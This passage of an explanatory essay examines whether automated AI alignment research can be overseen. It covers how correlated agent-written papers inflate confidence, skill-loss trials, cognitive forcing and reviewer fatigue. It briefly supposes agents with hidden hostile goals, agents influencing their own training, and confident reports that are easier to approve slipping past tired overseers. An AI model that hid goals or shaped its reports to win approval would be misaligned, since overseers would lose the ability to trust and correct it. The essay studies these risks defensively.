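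Invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose people start with a 20% chance that the agent has a hidden hostile goal, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each paper halves the odds. After ten independent papers they are

0.25 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024

which is a probability of about 0.02%, or one in 4,100.

Now suppose that after reading the papers, people still think there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, none of the papers is evidence of anything. In that case the risk is still 20%. The overall probability is

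(0.9 × 0.02%) + (0.1 × 20%) ≈ 2%

or one in 50. The second term accounts for nearly all of it. The table gives the result for different numbers of papers, with the doubt about the assumption held at 10%.

| Number of papers | Risk if they are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.0% |

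The second ten papers barely change the risk, but reducing the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 5% would halve the risk. An hour spent on the assumption is therefore worth far more than an hour spent checking the eleventh paper, but a reviewer who takes the papers one at a time may never be asked to consider the assumption. It could easily be made by default, without anyone having to choose it, if ten copies of one model each start from the theory most common in their training data.

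Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings. Others come from the agents' common training or from biases that the human reviewers share. A new ability can also connect previously unrelated papers. If the next agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out could be wrong at once.

One remedy is to rely on fewer papers, which an agent could select. People would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most, and that is also an essential decision.

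### Replies to the argument

Human research has the same faults, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Alignment researchers share assumptions and overlook subtle mistakes, and a reader of the note on safe feedback replied that people also find it hard to do alignment work without a measurable goal. The case against automation therefore depends on AI being worse on these points, which Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect but do not measure. Some of those reasons describe only a difference of degree, since human authors also want to please reviewers. The agents' common origin is a clearer difference, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, whereas even colleagues who trained in the same laboratory have read different things and made different mistakes.

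Another reply is that a fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise one at once. People disagree about how much of alignment research is like this. A verification engineer who commented on the paper argued that one important part is easier to supervise than it seems, because people can list the kinds of situation that matter, count how many the tests have covered, and check how the model behaved in each. Many small measurements would then replace one sweeping judgement. The engineer accepted that these measurements do not settle whether the tests are relevant to alignment.

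Oversight methods may also improve. In 2022 OpenAI reported that criticism written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries, even when the summaries were deliberately misleading. Carlsmith is unsure how much such methods can achieve. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were divided into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. He is more optimistic about overseeing AI that is only as good as the best human experts, which is all the plan requires at first.

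Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in the existing methods. Some of the smaller pieces will still need difficult judgements, and nobody has a satisfactory way of recombining the pieces when their uncertainties are connected. In the ten-paper example, a person could assess every paper correctly and still arrive at 0.02%.

A different objection, made since May, is that people will be harder to convince. They will know that some AI research is poor but not which, so they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main problem is wasted effort rather than false confidence.

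General distrust helps, but it can fail if there are enough papers. Suppose a sceptical reader lets each paper reduce the odds by only a tenth instead of a half. After ten papers the estimated risk is 8%, which is suitably cautious. After a hundred it is 0.0007%, because the reader has still counted the same assumption a hundred times, even though they discounted every paper.

Irving, one of the four researchers who wrote the paper, has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on alignment theory and experiments. In an interview recorded in June 2026, he told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that he expects a "phase shift" as models become more intelligent than people. Until then, people can usually judge a model's work and correct it. Afterwards, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving thinks that the companies' plans might work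 but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### Showing reviewers where the decisions are

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to improve human judgement, which they expect to be insufficient on their own. One is to design review software that requires agents to point out the important decisions in their work. If a reviewer has an hour for a study in which an agent made 60 choices, dividing the time evenly allows one minute for each. If the agent identifies the six most important choices, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each of those instead.

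This would make essential decisions less likely to get lost in delegated work, provided that the agent picks the right ones. An agent that did not realise that a filename could spoil a test would not include the choice of filename in the six. Reviewers could check the agent's selection by examining a few of the other 54 at random, though this would leave them less time for the rest.

One researcher who responded to the paper has tried building such software. The prototypes set out in advance what each study would test and deliver, and let a reviewer repeat an experiment with one click. They also showed which studies relied on the same data or assumptions, so if a dataset turned out to be faulty, the reviewer could see every study it put in doubt. The researcher still had not found a version useful enough to replace their ordinary way of working with agents.

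Another proposal is to condense the research. Every so often, an agent would write a few new papers to capture the findings of a much larger collection. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the accuracy of its predictions would measure how good the condensed version was. People could then read a handful of papers carefully instead of skimming thousands.

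However, the score would reward faithfulness to the original research rather than truth. If all the original papers relied on a false assumption, a condensed version that repeated it would predict their conclusions very well. The assumption might be easier to notice in five papers than in five thousand, especially if the agent had to state it. People could also map which conclusions depend on which assumptions, as engineers already do when they argue that a system is safe.

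These ideas need testing on problems where somebody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that an expert can judge but a novice cannot, and measuring how much each method helps the novice. They would also have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and have people try to find them with help from other agents. This would produce a list of the errors that get past each kind of review.

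## Whether people who delegate can still judge: trials of skill loss and of remedies

An agent that points out the most important choices in its work helps only a reviewer who can tell a good choice from a bad one. The claim that automation frees people for essential decisions therefore depends on people having the skill to make those decisions as well as the time. Researchers have begun to measure whether people who hand work to AI learn the skills they need to judge it, and whether people who already have those skills lose them.

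### Learning to program with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers. All used Python every week, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could consult a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

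The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether people can tell what is wrong with a piece of code and why, a skill they need to supervise a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

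The assistant saved little time in return. Its users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone who had the assistant completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Results differed greatly with how people used the assistant, as recordings of their screens showed.

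| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
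| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. The two highest scorers had also delegated the code, but then spent a few more minutes finding out how it worked. This suggests people can delegate writing code and still understand it. The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. Anthropic, where the two researchers did the work, also cautions that a quiz taken minutes later may not predict lasting skill.

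The design of the AI tool may also matter. In a study of bar-examination material, AI Cosmos, a system built for learning, produced larger immediate gains than an ordinary assistant (*AI Cosmos*, 2026). The advantage was about half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error. The study compared two AI tools, so it does not show whether people would have learned more without either.

Companies' usage records are unlikely to settle the question. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that these records mostly show people using skills they already have, and seldom show whether newcomers are learning them. A laboratory's output could therefore rise for years while its junior researchers learned less than their predecessors.

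### Endoscopists before, during and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They counted only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). At those rates, they would miss adenomas in 60 more patients per thousand. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other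 factors.

But nobody assigned doctors or periods at random, and three months on either side is too short to rule out a change in the patients, seasonal variation in detection, or a decline in the rate that had already begun.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

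| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group performed clearly better or worse than before, and the less experienced group's apparent gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

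This is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced group, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The others had gained many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Both studies could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps people look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover when it goes away. Researchers who work with agents every day would then resemble the Polish doctors, because they also keep using AI.

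Other studies found no loss of skill, or even a gain. Pedersen and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which detection without AI held steady over three years, and doctors who were already good at detection improved faster. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later examinations. That study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

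These doctors all kept examining the bowel themselves, while the AI drew boxes on the image they were watching. A researcher who hands over an analysis does not practise it at all, so a finding that endoscopists kept their skills is not good evidence that researchers who delegate will keep theirs.

### When people think critically about AI's work

People also have to use the skill they have. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people, who said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

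Respondents rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence that the AI could do the task was associated with half the odds of critical thinking. For example, if respondents at one confidence level thought critically about 75% of tasks (odds of 3 to 1), those one point higher would do so for 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1). Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with odds about 30% higher. If people lose confidence in a skill as they stop practising it, they may become less inclined to check the AI's work, though a one-time survey cannot show this.

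Lee and colleagues also report that people put less effort into finding information and solving problems, and more into verifying information and fitting the AI's solutions into their work. When respondents described their critical thinking, 125 mentioned checking output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, while only six mentioned thinking about their goal before they started.

That contrast seems to contradict the claim that automation turns attention towards the essential decisions. But the survey introduced critical thinking with examples such as checking an email's tone and verifying code, which may have led people to describe checking. Some people who thought hard about their goals may not have counted that thinking as part of using AI.

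The obstacles people reported are easier to interpret. Fifty-eight said they had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they did not know the subject, and 44 said they lacked time. One salesperson used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the results. A researcher whose agents produce more studies than before could easily be in the same position.

Agents also make it easier to work in an unfamiliar field. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that even senior researchers take longer to recognise important assumptions outside their specialty, and recommends holding back work in such areas until a suitable expert has reviewed it. It also notes that the survey does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

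### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement at the moment of decision, so that the person has to think. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this. An AI system can make people commit to an answer before they see its suggestion, make them wait for the suggestion, or show it only if they ask.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three forcing designs with 199 online workers. The participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained its choice, but it picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. The results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so the table combines them.

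| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to bad AI advice. They would still have done much better on those meals without the AI.

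Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must also have rejected some good advice. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it, although this difference could be due to chance. If those rates held for a better AI that was wrong about only 5% of meals, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. Forcing therefore makes most sense for decisions where following bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice, such as whether a model is safe to release.

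Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the other designs, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also reported slightly less trust in the forcing designs and slightly less willingness to use them, but these two differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its review software by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the version whose users catch the fewest mistakes.

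Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy hard thinking improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included finding the best replacement. The rest improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the idea from single answers to an AI's plans for writing tasks, which is closer to a researcher approving an agent's plan for a study. The researcher could write down a measure and a design before opening the agent's proposal, much as the automated alignment researchers had to write their papers before seeing results. Any difference between the two plans would then show the researcher a choice they might otherwise have approved without noticing.

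### When overseeing agents weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goals while following a rapid stream of plans, tool calls and permission requests. After approving many of these requests, they stop reading them closely. They also get less practice at the task, which makes them less able to spot problems, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

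Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to this older worry. Like Bowkis and colleagues, they expect training on people's approval to backfire. If tired reviewers question reports that admit doubts and approve short, confident ones, training will favour confident reports, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Lasting skill loss is the weakest step in the argument, because studies of colonoscopy have had mixed results. But the feedback loop does not depend on it, because a tired expert can approve bad work without having lost any skill.

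Their proposals fall into six groups:

- **Friction:** reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Decision design:** the agent presents related changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
- **Monitoring:** the organisation watches for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and plants known errors to see who catches them.
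- **Training:** people regularly do the task without AI.
- **Workload:** reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Roles:** reviewers know the subject, do not benefit from approving the work and have no targets for output.

Breaks, rotation and planted errors have the advantage of working even when a reviewer's judgement is already poor. Mitchell and colleagues do not test the proposals together, and they acknowledge that monitoring is workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know they are being timed could also just leave the page open longer.

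Measuring a reviewer's skill with planted errors is also slow. If a laboratory plants two errors a week for ten weeks and a reviewer catches 12 of the 20, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The laboratory would need to plant many more to notice a gradual decline, and would have to remove every one before anybody relied on the work.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. Several participants in the programming trial had already found ways to use AI and still learn, which gives the objection some support. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations may not solve the problem, because a tired reviewer may not read them and may take their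 mere presence as a sign of quality.

### A two-part test for delegating research

These remedies help people check what they have delegated. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026), a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, ask which tasks people should delegate. They assume that AI is already more accurate than people at the core tasks of science, so that their answer will still apply as models improve.

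They argue that science exists partly so that people understand the world and can decide together what to do in it. From this they derive a test with two parts:

- **Human understanding:** researchers may delegate a task only if the scientific community can still explain, defend and challenge the resulting claims without depending on the AI, and keeps the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. Those affected by research have authority over its goals and uses, and researchers over its methods.

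Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from training data makes a language model less likely to repeat private text word for word. The table applies Heidari and Mohseni's recommendations to this project.

| Phase | What agents may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Suggest questions; find earlier work | Choose one, give reasons and read the work it rests on |
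| Method | Suggest ways to detect duplicates and measure copying | Understand the method well enough to judge whether it fits |
| Investigation | Write the code and train the models, once the student could do so alone | Keep the skills to do and check this work |
| Validation | Repeat the training; find and fix bugs | Understand any fix that changes the result |
| Interpretation | Offer other readings | Decide what the result means and answer for it |
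| Writing | Polish the text | Work out the argument and defend every claim |
| Peer review | Check statistics and code; replicate the study | Judge the central argument |
| Supervision | Help with tasks the student has mastered | Decide when the student can delegate more |

Validation is the clearest case for delegation. A student who understands an experiment loses none of that understanding when an agent repeats it fifty times.

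It is less clear for investigation. The code has to define a near-duplicate, and an agent might define it as any two documents that share 80% of their phrases. At 60%, the code might also delete separate news reports of the same event, and the study would be testing something else. The threshold is part of the method, which the student must understand, but the agent chooses it while writing code, which the student may delegate. The test requires the student to be able to defend the threshold, which they cannot do if they do not know it exists.

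Whether the student can interpret a result depends on what counts as understanding it. Suppose the model copies private text in 2% of trials before the duplicates are removed and in 1.2% afterwards. The student may be able to defend the design and show that the smaller amount of data did not cause the drop, without knowing why the network memorises less. Researchers often cannot explain why a machine learning method works even when they have done everything by hand, so much of the field already falls short if understanding means knowing why. Researchers could delegate far more if understanding only meant being able to defend the experiment.

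Heidari and Mohseni partly address this by distinguishing verified findings, which somebody has checked by accepted methods, from understood findings, which people can also explain, defend and challenge. Researchers could use verified findings as long as they labelled them, and explaining the most consequential ones would become a priority.

Another difficulty is that the test concerns the whole scientific community. One student can safely delegate the code for removing duplicates because plenty of other people know how to write it, but if every student does the same, eventually nobody will know how. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore have students do the skill-building work themselves until they are competent, but the test includes no threshold for how many competent people a field needs.

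When a student agrees to a question that an agent suggested, nobody can see whether the student weighed the alternatives. Heidari and Mohseni accept this and instead ask that a named person give reasons for the choice and have real authority to reject the agent's suggestion. People can invent reasons after choosing, but questions in an examination or a talk may reveal that they did. The STOC conference relies on the same idea when it requires authors to explain their papers on video.

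Insisting that people understand the research could lead to deaths if AI would find a cure sooner without that requirement. Heidari and Mohseni would allow doctors to use a treatment that works before anyone can explain it. In exceptional emergencies, they would also allow researchers to skip the work of understanding, provided that those affected or their representatives decide this democratically and the researchers disclose it. An AI company therefore could not exempt itself because it considered its safety research too urgent to wait for people to understand it.

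Heidari's own use of AI is a borderline case. She wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft herself, but discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. Readers can't tell from this whether she weighed every word or simply liked how it sounded. She also presented the work at a lunch seminar, where colleagues could question her, and revised the paper in response.
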